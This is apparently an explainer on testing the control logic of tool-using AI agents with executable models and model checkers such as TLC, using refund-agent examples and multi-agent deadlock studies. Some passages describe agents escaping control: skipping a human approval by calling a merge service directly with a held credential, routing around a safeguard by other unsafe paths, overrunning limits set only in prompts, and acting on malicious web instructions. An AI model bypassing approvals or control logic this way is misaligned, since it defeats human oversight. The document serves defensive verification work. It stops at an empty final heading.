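# Testing the control logic of tool-using AI agents with executable models before deployment

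## Control logic, design review and executable models

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions are calls to tools, such as reading a file, running a command, looking up an order or sending a payment. Terminology is still loose, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Under this definition, an agent consists of a language model, tools and a loop.

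The agent's control loop can cause damage however capable the language model is. For example, if the loop retries a payment whenever a confirmation fails to arrive, a customer may get paid twice. Developers write the loop's code, so they can also describe it as an executable model, a description that a computer can run or search, and look for such faults before the agent is connected to real systems.

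### One request through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents the software behind the coding agent Claude Code, using the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The software assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far. The language model then proposes a tool call, here a command that runs the tests. The command does not run until the software has checked it against its permission rules. The software then runs the command, blocks it or leaves the decision to a person. If the software blocks the command, the language model receives a rejection message in place of the result and usually tries something else.

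Here the command runs and three tests fail. The software adds that output to the conversation and calls the language model again. The language model's second reply contains a tool call to read the two relevant files. Its third contains calls to edit the code and rerun the tests, which now pass. The loop ends after the fourth reply because it contains only text and no tool call.

That stopping rule does not depend on whether the tests passed. A run can also end on an error or when it reaches a cap on turns or spending, though Anthropic leaves both caps off by default. A cap of two turns would have ended this run before the edit and left the file broken, even with the same language model and the same request.

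### What developers fix and what the language model decides

Control logic is the part of an agent that developers fix in advance: its loops, routing between steps, retries, permissions, approval steps, shared state and stopping rules. The language model's behaviour comes from training, not written rules. At run time, its output determines which tool the agent calls, with what arguments and, in most designs, when the task counts as finished.

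Developers make very different choices about control logic. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, including how each responds when the language model gets stuck and repeats itself. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls and has a default limit of 100 turns. OpenCode asks the user whether to continue after three identical calls in a row. Hermes has a hard stop after eight identical failures, but it is off by default, leaving only warnings added to the tool results. Pi deliberately has no turn limit, repetition check or spending limit, and runs until the language model stops calling tools.

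A rule in the prompt does not count as control logic, even if it is phrased as a limit. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two agents that ran similar loops of writing and reviewing code. CodeScribe enforced its limits in software and stayed within them. The other agent, built on Claude Code, had limits only in its prompts, and its writing phases often exceeded them; one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. The Claude Code agent had only three runs, and the two systems also differed in how they kept notes between sessions, so the comparison gives no usable rate of overrun, but it does show that a limit in a prompt can fail outright. Barbaste and colleagues found that rules of behaviour had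 moved from prompts into configuration over a single quarter of 2026, so developers seem to have reached the same conclusion.

The two parts sometimes overlap. Claude Code has a permission mode in which a trained classifier approves or denies tool calls, and Gemini CLI, after thirty turns on one prompt, uses a language model to check whether the conversation is stuck in a loop. In such designs, developers fix where the check happens, but a learned component determines its result.

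How much fixed logic an agent needs depends mostly on whether anyone can list the steps beforehand. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's 2024 advice to use a predefined workflow when the subtasks are known, and to let the language model choose its next action when that choice depends on intermediate findings. Program repair needs this flexibility because the failing test determines which file to open next. Much business work, however, has subtasks that are known in advance. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used predefined workflows. One always went through coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification in that order, with the language model carrying out each subtask. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene.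 The teams gave controllability and reliability as their reasons.

At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent is a research agent of roughly 100 lines, with one loop, one tool that runs shell commands, and a few limits. Its control logic is easy to check, but checking it finds few problems because nearly everything that could go wrong is in the commands the language model writes. The methods described below are most useful for agents with long workflows, approvals, retries and several components that share state.

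### A workflow that cannot finish

LangGraph, a widely used library from the company LangChain, represents a workflow as a graph. Nodes do the work, edges determine what runs next, and all nodes share a common state. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a control fault. A "research" node hands over to "analyze", which hands over to "verify". The only edge out of "verify" leads back to "analyze", because the developer has left out the branch for work that passes. LangGraph compiles this graph without reporting a problem, and each step looks sensible, since a verifier should be able to send work back.

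Such a run does eventually end, because LangGraph counts steps and raises an error at a maximum. LangChain's help page for that error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, shows a loop between two nodes as a common cause. By then the developer has paid for every step up to the limit, and the agent has no answer to return. The page also explains how to raise the limit, because some complex graphs reach it legitimately. A developer who mistakes a faulty loop for one of these graphs and raises the limit will pay for more steps before the run fails.

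Chen and colleagues connect this workflow to a real bill of $47,000, but the sourcing is too weak for the figure to count as evidence. They cite Anhaia's blog post *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which retells an article on Medium. They also give $50 as the proper ceiling for such a run, but that figure is a spending cap Anhaia suggested afterwards. The story comes from GetOnStack, a company developing a product to prevent failures of this kind. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the company's account and warns that it is promotional. The weekly costs in that account are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, not $47,000. Both retellings describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification, which can happen without any faulty edge in a graph.

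If the developer adds the missing branch and lets the language model's verdict decide between "finish" and "analyze again", the graph has a way out, but nothing guarantees that the model will ever take it. A counter in the control logic that allows at most three revisions guarantees that the loop ends.

### Four ways to check before release

Developers can look for such faults before release in four ways, which differ in what they need and in what they produce.

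| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | A design, its code or its workflow graph, with a person or a language model to read it | A judgement and a list of suspected faults |
| Static analysis | Code or a workflow graph, and a set of fixed rules | The places where a rule matches |
| Running a control model | An executable model of the control logic, a property to check, and bounds on the search | Steps that lead to a violation, or a report that the search found none within the bounds |
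| Running the agent in a simulated environment | The real control code and language model, stand-ins for tools and users, and a set of tasks | Transcripts, outcomes and failure rates on those tasks |

A design review takes little effort and can catch almost any fault, including a requirement that makes no sense, but the reviewer has to imagine how the system will run. The reviewer may now be a language model. Chen and colleagues gave several models the source of one workflow at a time, with the comments removed, and asked whether it had any of six kinds of fault and which node or edge was responsible. Static analysis depends less on imagining runs. Chen and colleagues' own analyser, APSIS, converts the workflow into a graph and flags any cycle that has no exit, usually in under a second, but it cannot flag a kind of fault that nobody has written a rule for.

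A control model is an executable model of an agent's control logic. A program can run the model many times with different events, or a model checker can search every state the model can reach within set bounds. Researchers have used formal models to analyse business-process workflows since at least the 1990s, so the approach predates language models by decades. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, names SPIN and NuSMV among the established model checkers. The drawback is that somebody has to write the control model and keep it consistent with the code.

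Only the last method tests the language model itself. But each run follows one path, and another run of the same task may follow a different one, so the results are frequencies.

Any of the four methods would catch the "verify" loop. A reader can find it by tracing three arrows, and a simulated run will hit the step limit. We therefore can't use this example to rank the methods. That would require faults that depend on the order of events.

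### A refund, run seven ways

For example, the control logic of an agent that refunds orders might send a request to a payment service and stop if a confirmation arrives. If none arrives in time, it sends the request once more. The payment service in this example treats every request as new.

A state is everything the control model must record about one moment, for example "one request sent, one refund paid, no confirmation yet". A transition is a single step from one state to the next, such as the arrival of the confirmation. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, such as "no order is refunded twice".

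Each request has three possible outcomes. The service pays and the confirmation arrives, the service pays but the confirmation is lost, or the request is lost and the service never pays. The control logic cannot distinguish the second outcome from the third, because no confirmation arrives in either. The first outcome ends the run, and each of the other two leads to a second request with the same three outcomes. That makes 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 possible runs, and in two of them the customer receives two refunds. A model checker would report one of those two as a counterexample, which lists the steps that lead to the violation: request, payment, lost confirmation, second request, second payment.

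Coverage is the share of a stated list, here the seven runs, that a test has exercised. If the simulated payment service always confirms, the test covers one of the seven runs and passes. Fidelity is how closely a simulated part behaves like the real one in the ways that matter to the test. A simulated payment service that never loses a confirmation has too little fidelity to expose this fault, even if its messages match the real ones word for word.

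The "verify" loop breaks a different kind of property, that every run eventually finishes. No single state violates this property. Developers often turn such a property into an invariant by limiting a count, as in "no run revises the analysis more than three times".

### What the evidence has to settle

An experienced engineer might spot the double refund on reading "retry once after a timeout". The first question is therefore whether executing a control model finds enough faults that reading misses to justify building the model. A fair test would apply both methods to the same designs with known faults and count false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who objects to every design misses nothing. The readers would need to include a strong language model, because that is now the cheap alternative. The test would also have to separate the effect of running the control model from that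 of writing it, because someone writing down what happens after a lost confirmation may notice the fault before any search begins.

If the developer gives each refund an identifier so that the payment service ignores repeats, all seven runs satisfy the invariant. This doesn't show whether the language model picked the right order or amount, or whether a customer persuaded it to issue a refund that company policy forbids. The result also depends on whether the control model matches the code and whether the property expresses what its author meant. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the intended meaning.

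A check that works as intended on each action can still leave the task in a bad state. Dantas and colleagues review a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The finding rests on this study alone, and Dantas and colleagues ask for independent replication.

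## Modelling an agent with the language model's choices left open

Nobody can write rules that predict which tool a language model will call next, so a control model represents each point where the real agent would consult the language model as an open choice. It lists the actions that the surrounding code would accept there and allows any of them. A model checker follows every listed action, so its search covers whichever one the language model picks.

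The modeller chooses the variables that describe a moment in a run and lists the actions that change them, leaving a choice open wherever the language model decides. The modeller then states the properties to check and sets bounds so that the search can end. If the search produces a counterexample, the modeller reads it, repairs the design and searches again.

### States, steps and the search

Formally, a transition system is a triple (S, S₀, →). S is the set of states, each of which assigns a value to every variable, and S₀ is the set of initial states. The relation s → t holds when the system can move from s to t in one step. A state with several successors represents an open choice. A state is reachable if a finite chain of steps leads to it from an initial state.

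To check an invariant by breadth-first search, the checker puts the initial states in a queue and in a set of seen states. It then repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue, computes all its successors, and tests the invariant on each one it has not seen. It adds these new states to the set and to the back of the queue. When the queue is empty, the checker has tested every reachable state. States leave the queue in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation found is one of the nearest. *TLC Model Checker* explains that one such checker stores a short hash of each seen state to save memory, and records how it reached each state so that it can rebuild the shortest path to a violation.

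That checker, TLC, belongs to TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport describes it as a language for modelling software above the level of code, and recommends that most engineers start with PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+, because it is easiest. SPIN reads models written in a language called Promela, and NuSMV has its own input language. *Agentproof* (2026) estimates that writing a control model by hand takes about 60 lines of Promela for an email-sorting workflow with eight nodes. The paper presents a competing tool that extracts the graph automatically, so a high estimate would favour its approach, but 60 lines is not many.

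A newer kind of tool makes this translation unnecessary. Stately's *Testing and verification* documents a toolkit, still in alpha release, in which the developer writes the agent as a state machine and explores that machine without calling a language model. At each decision, the search follows a branch for every event the language model could choose, except those that a condition in the code rejects. In one example, a customer requests a refund of 5,000, but the code allows automatic approval only up to 100. The search drops the automatic branch and finds that a person's decision can lead to either "refunded" or "denied". A developer can also check whether a bad state is reachable. The result includes a value called "complete", and "not reachable" is a proof only if that value is true. Otherwise, the search may have stopped at a limit before reaching that state.

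### What goes on the list

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built as a state machine, which makes it easy to locate the choices left to the language model. In each state, the software gives the language model the available transitions and a record of the run so far, and the language model selects a transition. The paper represents this selection as a policy, a function that maps the state, the available transitions and the record to an event. A control model of such an agent keeps the list of transitions and leaves out the policy.

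A rule in the prompt is not control logic, so it does not remove any of the language model's choices from the list. If the prompt forbids a second refund but the code would carry one out, the second refund stays on the list.

The executable model also leaves open how people and outside services respond. A person asked for approval may agree or decline, and a payment service may reply or not, so the search explores both outcomes in each case.

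### A refund agent with two orders

The following agent is a made-up example, not a published case. It handles refund requests for two orders, A and B. The language model can send a refund, stop, or ask a person to approve a refund. When the person approves, the software sets a flag, and it sends a refund only if the flag is set. If the payment service doesn't reply, the software resends the request once, then gives up if there is still no reply. The software clears the flag when a refund attempt ends or when the language model asks for another approval. As in the earlier example, the payment service treats every request as new.

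| Variable | Values | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Step | choosing, waiting for the person, waiting for the service, stopped | 4 |
| Order in hand | none, A, B | 3 |
| Approval flag | no, yes | 2 |
| Requests sent for this refund | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Refunds paid, for A and for B | 0, 1, "2 or more" for each | 9 |
| Person has said yes, to A and to B | no, yes for each | 4 |

Multiplying the counts gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 4 = 2,592, an upper bound on the number of states. Treating every total above one as "2 or more" keeps that number finite even if the language model generates refund requests indefinitely. The last row, which has no counterpart in the agent, records what the person actually approved so that the author can state a property about it.

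In TLA+, sending a refund and the language model's open choice look like this:

```
Refund(x) ==
    /\ step = "choosing"
    /\ approved = TRUE
    /\ step' = "service"
    /\ order' = x
    /\ requests' = 1
    /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, paid, saidYes>>

LanguageModel ==
    \/ Stop
    \/ \E x \in {"A", "B"} : Ask(x) \/ Refund(x)
```

The sign `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "for some", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The software accepts the action when the first two lines of `Refund` are true. The second definition is the only part of the control model that describes the language model.

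As before, the service may pay and reply, pay but have its reply lost, or never receive the request. Resending happens in the same step as the loss. The author states two invariants: no order is refunded twice, and no order is refunded unless the person said yes to that order.

Sixteen states lie within three steps of the start, and all of them satisfy both invariants. At the fourth step the search finds a violation:

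1. The language model asks for approval of order A.
2. The person approves.
3. The language model sends a refund for order B.
4. The service pays order B.

The flag recorded that the person had given approval, but not which order they had approved. To fix this, the developer stores the name of the approved order in the flag, and the software compares it with the order about to be refunded. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes the same kind of fix for real workflows, with the software recording the person's decision and enforcing it when the irreversible action is taken. The flag now has three possible values, which raises the bound to 3,888 states.

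The next search gets one step further before it fails:

1. The language model asks for approval of order A.
2. The person approves.
3. The language model sends the refund.
4. The service pays, the reply is lost, and the software resends the request.
5. The service pays again.

The usual fix is an idempotency key, the identifier mentioned earlier. Suppose the software creates a new key each time the language model starts a refund and reuses that key when it resends the request. The control model then needs one more variable, to record whether the service has already acted on the current key. The five-step path disappears, but the search finds one with eight steps. The language model requests a refund, the person approves it, the software sends the request, and the service pays and replies. Then the same four steps repeat for the same order under a new key. A search limited to seven steps would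 have found no fault.

If the software instead derives the key from the order number, the service ignores any later request for that order, whatever caused it, and the model no longer needs the extra variable. This time the queue empties after 84 reachable states, out of the 3,888 combinations, and all 84 satisfy both invariants. However, a customer who returns two items from one order on different days can no longer get two partial refunds. A developer who needs to allow those must change the invariant as well as the key.

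Measurements on real agents suggest that it matters whether the language model or the surrounding software chooses the key. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine language models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of simulated services that sometimes lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. Refunding a charge a second time has no effect in that sandbox, so the fault above could not occur there, but repeated charges, emails and deployments count as duplicates. When every write accepted a key and the language model was left to choose it, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or had changed the key when it retried. When software attached the keys instead, every action happened exactly once in 99% of episodes.

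### Why the result holds for any language model

The 84 states contain no assumption about how the language model decides, so the result holds however it decides. Any run of the real agent starts in one of the control model's initial states. If the run has matched the control model up to some point and the language model acts next, it picks something the code accepts. Everything the code accepts is on the list, so the control model has a matching step. The same reasoning applies if the person or the service acts next. By induction, the control model contains the whole run. Every state in the control model satisfies the invariant, so every state in the run does too.

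The conclusion does not depend on how often the language model picks an action or why. It therefore covers a language model that makes a mistake, one that has read malicious instructions on a web page, and one that is trying to get around the control logic. Developers can also replace the language model without repeating the search, as long as the code stays the same.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a general version. They add to each transition the action the language model issued and the external event the software produced in response. Their theorem assumes that the abstract system obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions, and that every step of the concrete system matches a step of the abstract one. Any conclusion about a deployed agent also requires that every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface.

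They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved that it permits file reads only inside a set folder, calls only to tools on an approved list, and no more steps than its limit. The proofs are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Deductive proofs like these do not enumerate states, so they need no limit on the number of states, but they do have to be written, which language models did here.

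Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, reaches a similar result for a different design, where several agents propose changes and a central component accepts only those that preserve the invariants. Sterling represents all replies from language models and tools as one arbitrary sequence and proves that the invariants hold for every such sequence. The central component is needed because an agent that sees only its own part of the state cannot tell when its purchase and another agent's would together exceed a shared budget. For example, if two agents share a budget of $100,000, purchases of $45,000 and $60,000 are each affordable but together exceed it.

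Invariants that hold in the control model also hold for the real agent, even if the control model allows behaviour that the agent never shows. But the control model being able to reach a good state doesn't show that the real agent will be able to, because a real language model may never make the choices that lead there.

### Where the premise fails

This works only if the list of actions is long enough. Suppose the developer had instead repaired the retry by having the software look up whether the refund had gone through and resend the request only if it had not. With the three outcomes listed above, the search would find no run in which the refund is paid twice. But the request could also be delayed, which is a fourth outcome. The lookup would then find nothing, the software would resend the request, and both requests would go through.

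Li proves that checking alone cannot close this gap. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent cannot distinguish it from one that will never arrive. An agent that reliably completes the task when a request is lost must resend at some point, and if a delayed request is still in flight at that point, the same agent will resend it and cause a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the developer knows how long a request can stay in flight. The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Frontier language models told to act exactly once caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was still in flight.

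Checking before retrying is still much better than retrying blindly. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that retried without checking duplicated its action in 32% to 76% of runs, depending on fault severity, while one that checked first did so in 0% to 20%. But a developer who had modelled three outcomes would have expected 0% at every severity.

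A model can also omit an action that lets the agent bypass the control logic. *Guarded Commits* gives the example of an agent that merges code after a person approves. If the agent holds the credential for the merge service, it can call that service directly and skip the approval. The credential therefore has to be held by a component that checks for approval before it merges. A control model that includes only the route through approval would pass whether the agent or that component held the credential.

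Stately's toolkit can catch some simpler omissions, though no tool can warn about an event that the developer never wrote down. By default, the toolkit's search sends events without their contents, so a condition such as "amount at most 100" rejects the event and the search never explores the states that would follow. The toolkit lists such events and reports the search as incomplete. Its documentation recommends supplying values on both sides of each threshold, for example 100 and 100.01, since amounts between two thresholds take the same branch.

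A tool call can also be harmful because of the content of its arguments. The refund model has no variable for the amount, so it would pass an agent that refunds $5,000 on a $50 order. Adding a variable for the amount is easy, but representing the meaning of a message is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that uses a permitted tool to send an approved recipient a file with an ordinary name. The file contains material that the user had prohibited the agent from sending, which earlier steps had put there. A control model could catch this if it had a variable for where each file's contents came from and the software recorded that reliably. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation out of their guarantee because judging them requires interpreting what the language model wrote.

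A command shell defeats the method more completely, because one tool call can delete files, send data over the network or start another program. If "run a command" is modelled as an action that can change anything, the search breaks almost every invariant in one step, but if it is modelled as harmless, the invariants hold without showing that the real agent is safe. Moon and Varshney accept that, with a general shell, they can guarantee only what the restrictions on the shell enforce, such as a sandbox that isolates the process from the rest of the machine. The practical answer is to give the agent narrow tools, such as one that only runs the test suite, but many coding agents are useful because they have a shell.

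*SoK* (2025), a paper on how permissions are granted to agents, goes further. It argues that an agent loop with external memory and recursive tool use can carry out any computation, so predicting where it will end is equivalent to the halting problem and nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. This equivalence applies to agents without limits, so it does not rule out answers about restricted ones. The refund agent's control logic, for example, has 84 reachable states, which a computer can list in well under a second.

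Even with a complete list of actions, the invariant may not express the real policy, and Sterling notes that the software will still enforce it. A property can also be trivially true. Moon and Varshney had language models write formal specifications from a template, and in one case the template had no field for the effect that mattered. A language model that could see the implementation left the nearest field unused, so the property about that field was true in every state, and the specification passed all three of their quality checks. A developer can guard against this by adding a known fault to the control model and confirming that the search finds it.

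### False alarms and too many states

Some counterexamples will look absurd because an open choice includes actions that no sensible language model would take. A developer might dismiss the eight-step path above because a good language model would not request a refund it has just made. Deleting that choice from the control model removes the counterexample, but the result then holds only for language models that behave as the developer expects. If the software itself refuses the request, the control model can omit the choice and the result still holds for all language models.

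Whether an alarm is false can also depend on the language model and on how many episodes the agent runs. In Li's experiments, weaker language models duplicated a write after a lost reply in 18% of episodes, while frontier models did so in 0.5%. A company that relied on the lower figure and later switched to a cheaper language model would lose that protection without any change to the code. Even 0.5% means about 50 duplicates in 10,000 such episodes. Assigning probabilities to the language model's choices would show how often a fault occurs, but those probabilities have to be measured for a particular language model.

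The other drawback is size, because each new variable multiplies the number of possible states. The repaired refund model has 84 reachable states with two orders, 351 with three and 2,283,228 with ten, although the agent still handles only one refund at a time. Published control models grow in the same way. *Pramana* (2026), which specifies how agents verify one another's claims, divided its checks among three small models with 38,563 states in total and found no violations. A search of a larger configuration, with three claims, two agents and two verifiers, had explored more than 166 million states when the computing resources ran out. It had found no violation by then, but the states it did not reach could still contain one.

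Authors therefore keep their models small and argue that this is enough. *Token Coherence* (2026), on agents that share documents, checks three agents, with about 2,400 states. Its author expects the properties to hold for ten because the agents are interchangeable, but says this is unverified. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) limits its searches to twelve operations and builds a separate model for each family of invariants. It justifies the small scale by pointing to real incidents that needed only one exposed tool or endpoint, and it treats TLC as a way of generating counterexamples within those limits, which seems the right way to read most such results. TLC checks every reachable state within its bounds, as *TraceFix* (2026) points out for its own models of cooperating agents, so a counterexample is a definite fault in the control model, but a clean result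 covers only the sizes for which the search finished.

TLC stops at the first violation, so a short path to one fault can hide a longer path to another, as the four-step path did in the refund example. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests agent protocols, avoids this by running a separate search for each of its eleven invariants and gets a counterexample for every one that fails.

The modeller has to judge how much detail to include. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint with a small synthetic evaluation, explains that if the states are too fine there are too many to search, and if they are too coarse the modeller cannot express the property. The approval flag in the refund agent shows the second problem. Without the row that records which order the person approved, no invariant could have distinguished A from B.

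### Proving that the agent finishes

Both refund invariants are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to violate one, and a search of the states can find that run. But an agent that never refunds anybody satisfies both, so developers also want liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The most common of these is termination. No finite run can violate a liveness property, since the agent could still finish later. In a finite transition system, a violation is a path that enters a cycle and stays there.

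Open choices easily produce such cycles. In the repaired refund model, the language model asks for approval of order A and the person declines. The control model then returns to its initial state, and nothing prevents the same two steps from repeating forever. The author could add the assumption that the language model eventually chooses to stop. The proof would then succeed, but it would depend on the behaviour of a learned component, which the open choice was supposed to avoid.

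As with the "verify" loop, a limit in the control logic makes that assumption unnecessary. Each request for approval accounts for at most five steps: the request itself, the approval, the refund and two attempts at payment. If the software allows three requests, every run ends within 16 steps, including the final stop. This proves that the agent stops, but the language model may still use all three requests on order A and leave order B's customer without a refund. The limit on steps also doesn't limit how long a run takes. The usual form of a TLA+ specification allows the system to do nothing for any length of time. That is harmless for an invariant, but a person who never answers the approval request can keep the agent waiting indefinitely unless the software has a timeout.

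Limits can fail when they interact. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. This restores the attempts of the steps that run again. If each step has its own repair budget, two steps can send work back to each other for ever without either budget running out. A single repair budget for the whole workflow prevents this, because the number of repairs left can only go down, even when a repair restores attempts. The worst case is then the total number of attempts per round multiplied by one more than the number of repairs. For example, two steps with three attempts each and a shared budget of two repairs can make at most 6 × 3 = 18 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that no general procedure can determine whether a workflow terminates for every workflow that restores budgets in this way, so they offer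 sufficient conditions for termination.

An agent meant to run indefinitely, such as a chat assistant, has no final state, so Stately's search always ends at its depth limit, which is eight branch points unless the developer raises it. The search can show at most that no path of that length leads to the bad state.

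## Checking how agents coordinate, then running them

The refund agent worked alone. When several agents share files, machines or accounts, each may have to wait for another, and the team can get stuck even if no single agent makes a mistake. In a deadlock, agents wait for each other and none can continue. In a livelock, they keep acting, for example by passing the same request back and forth, without making progress.

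Both problems are much older than language models, but slow agents make deadlock more likely. A lock reserves an item for one user. Databases hold locks for milliseconds, while an agent may hold one for minutes as its language model generates a reply. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran agents on ten workloads where they competed for the same resources. Under a standard database scheme that keeps every lock until the work is finished, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns.

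The rules that agents follow can also affect whether they deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. When all five acted at once without exchanging messages, the teams deadlocked in 25% to 90% of episodes, depending on the language model. Diners who moved at random deadlocked in 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, but it did not deadlock in 20 episodes once the prompt told odd and even diners to reach for opposite forks first. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought the rate to zero, while a single round left it at 87%.

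Good rules can therefore prevent deadlock, but somebody has to find them for each new task. In *TraceFix*, a group at Rutgers University had a language model write the rules and used TLC to search them for faults. The group then ran the teams of agents, so the results also show whether teams fail less often when TLC finds no faults in their rules.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

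The process starts with a plain-language description of the task. It lists the agents, the resources they share, who can send messages to whom, and the available tools. It does not specify the order in which agents should take locks or what they should do when a step fails.

Claude Opus 4.6 first turns this description into a "topology", which lists the agents, the locks, any counters for supplies such as laboratory samples, and the channels. A channel is a one-way message queue with a fixed set of labels, such as "submit" or "revise". A program rejects any topology with an obvious error, such as a channel to an agent that does not exist.

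Claude then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. Where an agent must decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, an "either/or" statement leaves the choice open. TLC follows both branches, in every order the agents could act. It checks that no two agents hold the same lock at the same time, and that the agents never reach a state where some have not finished but none can act. It also checks that they leave no locks held or messages unread when they finish. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the steps, but not the topology, and TLC searches again.

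Once the search finds no errors, software copies each agent's steps word for word into that agent's prompt. While the team runs, a monitor checks every attempt to send or receive a message, or to take or release a lock. It rejects any attempt that uses a channel, lock or label not declared in the topology.

### What the search found

The group wrote 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. The protocols for 30 of them passed the first check: 14 of the 16 easy tasks, 12 of the 16 medium ones and 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs, 11 of them after a single repair. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 per task on average. Most of that went to the language model, since TLC needed less than a minute to check each finished protocol.

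All nine tasks with locks but no channels passed on the first attempt, including a seven-philosopher version of the dining philosophers problem. Claude made every agent take locks in a fixed order, which is the standard way to prevent deadlock. The failures occurred in tasks where messages interacted with retries, branches or multi-step exchanges.

The 18 tasks needed 29 repair attempts in total, but not every attempt corrected a fault in the design.

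| Problem | Attempts | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock: an agent commits to waiting for one message before it knows which will arrive | 7 | The design or PlusCal, depending on how real agents receive messages |
| Deadlock: an agent stops while others still need it | 6 | The design |
| Deadlock: no cause given | 7 | Unknown |
| TLC ran out of time | 5 | The size of the control model |
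| PlusCal syntax error | 3 | The modelling language |
| Unread message at the end | 1 | The design |

The first row comes from a detail of PlusCal, which this simplified fragment illustrates:

```
Choose:
  either
    WaitA: receive(from_a);
  or
    WaitB: receive(from_b);
  end either;
```

Each label marks the start of a new step. The agent therefore chooses a branch in one step and receives the message in the next, so it can choose to wait for A when only B will send a message. Without the two inner labels, choosing and receiving become a single step, and the agent can only take a branch whose message has already arrived. If a real agent can listen to both channels at once, the deadlock existed only in the PlusCal version. If it has to pick one channel and wait, the real team could deadlock in the same way.

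Between 7 and 21 of the 29 attempts therefore dealt with design faults. Eight others dealt with syntax errors and slow searches, which are problems that come with using a model checker.

### An agent that stops too early

In one of the hard tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers write sections, a data analyst produces their figures, a reviewer accepts sections or returns them, and an editor assembles the paper. In Claude's first version, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a deadlock at the end of a 97-step path, which finishes roughly like this:

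1. The analyst has answered all four researchers and stops.
2. Researcher D, whose section the reviewer has returned, asks the analyst for new figures.
3. D waits for the figures, which will never come.
4. The reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

A test in which the reviewer accepts every section the first time would pass. Claude changed the analyst to accept requests from any researcher in any order, and to stop only when all four had finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, stopping after a fixed number of approvals, which a second repair corrected. TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

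The six deadlocks of this kind all occur because an agent stops after an expected number of messages, but a retry elsewhere in the team produces one more.

### Running the teams

The group ran each of the 48 tasks in a simulated environment with four ways of coordinating the agents, which it calls runtimes. It used two language models, injected zero, one or two tool failures, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs.

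The monitored runtime is the one described above. In the mediator runtime, a central component carries out all lock and message operations on the agents' behalf. Prompt-only teams have the same tools and prompts derived from the protocol, but the software checks only that a requested tool exists. Chat-only teams have a shared chat room and no locks or channels. With gpt-5-mini, each runtime had 432 runs:

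| Runtime | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest stuck teams, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. It could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so objectives remained unfinished. Among chat-only agents, 61% of tool calls were for something another agent was already using. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations that the topology did not allow, or about three per run.

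With gpt-5-nano, a weaker language model, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediator runtimes and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The smaller drop is better evidence for enforcing rules at run time than for model checking. *TraceFix* credits the verified protocol with softening the fall, but the prompt-only teams also had prompts derived from that protocol, without enforcement.

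Some of these tasks may not need a team. A single agent working in sequence cannot deadlock with another agent, and it cost about $0.10 per run, compared with $0.19 for a monitored team. But it took 304 seconds on average, while the team took 93.

### The effect of the check itself
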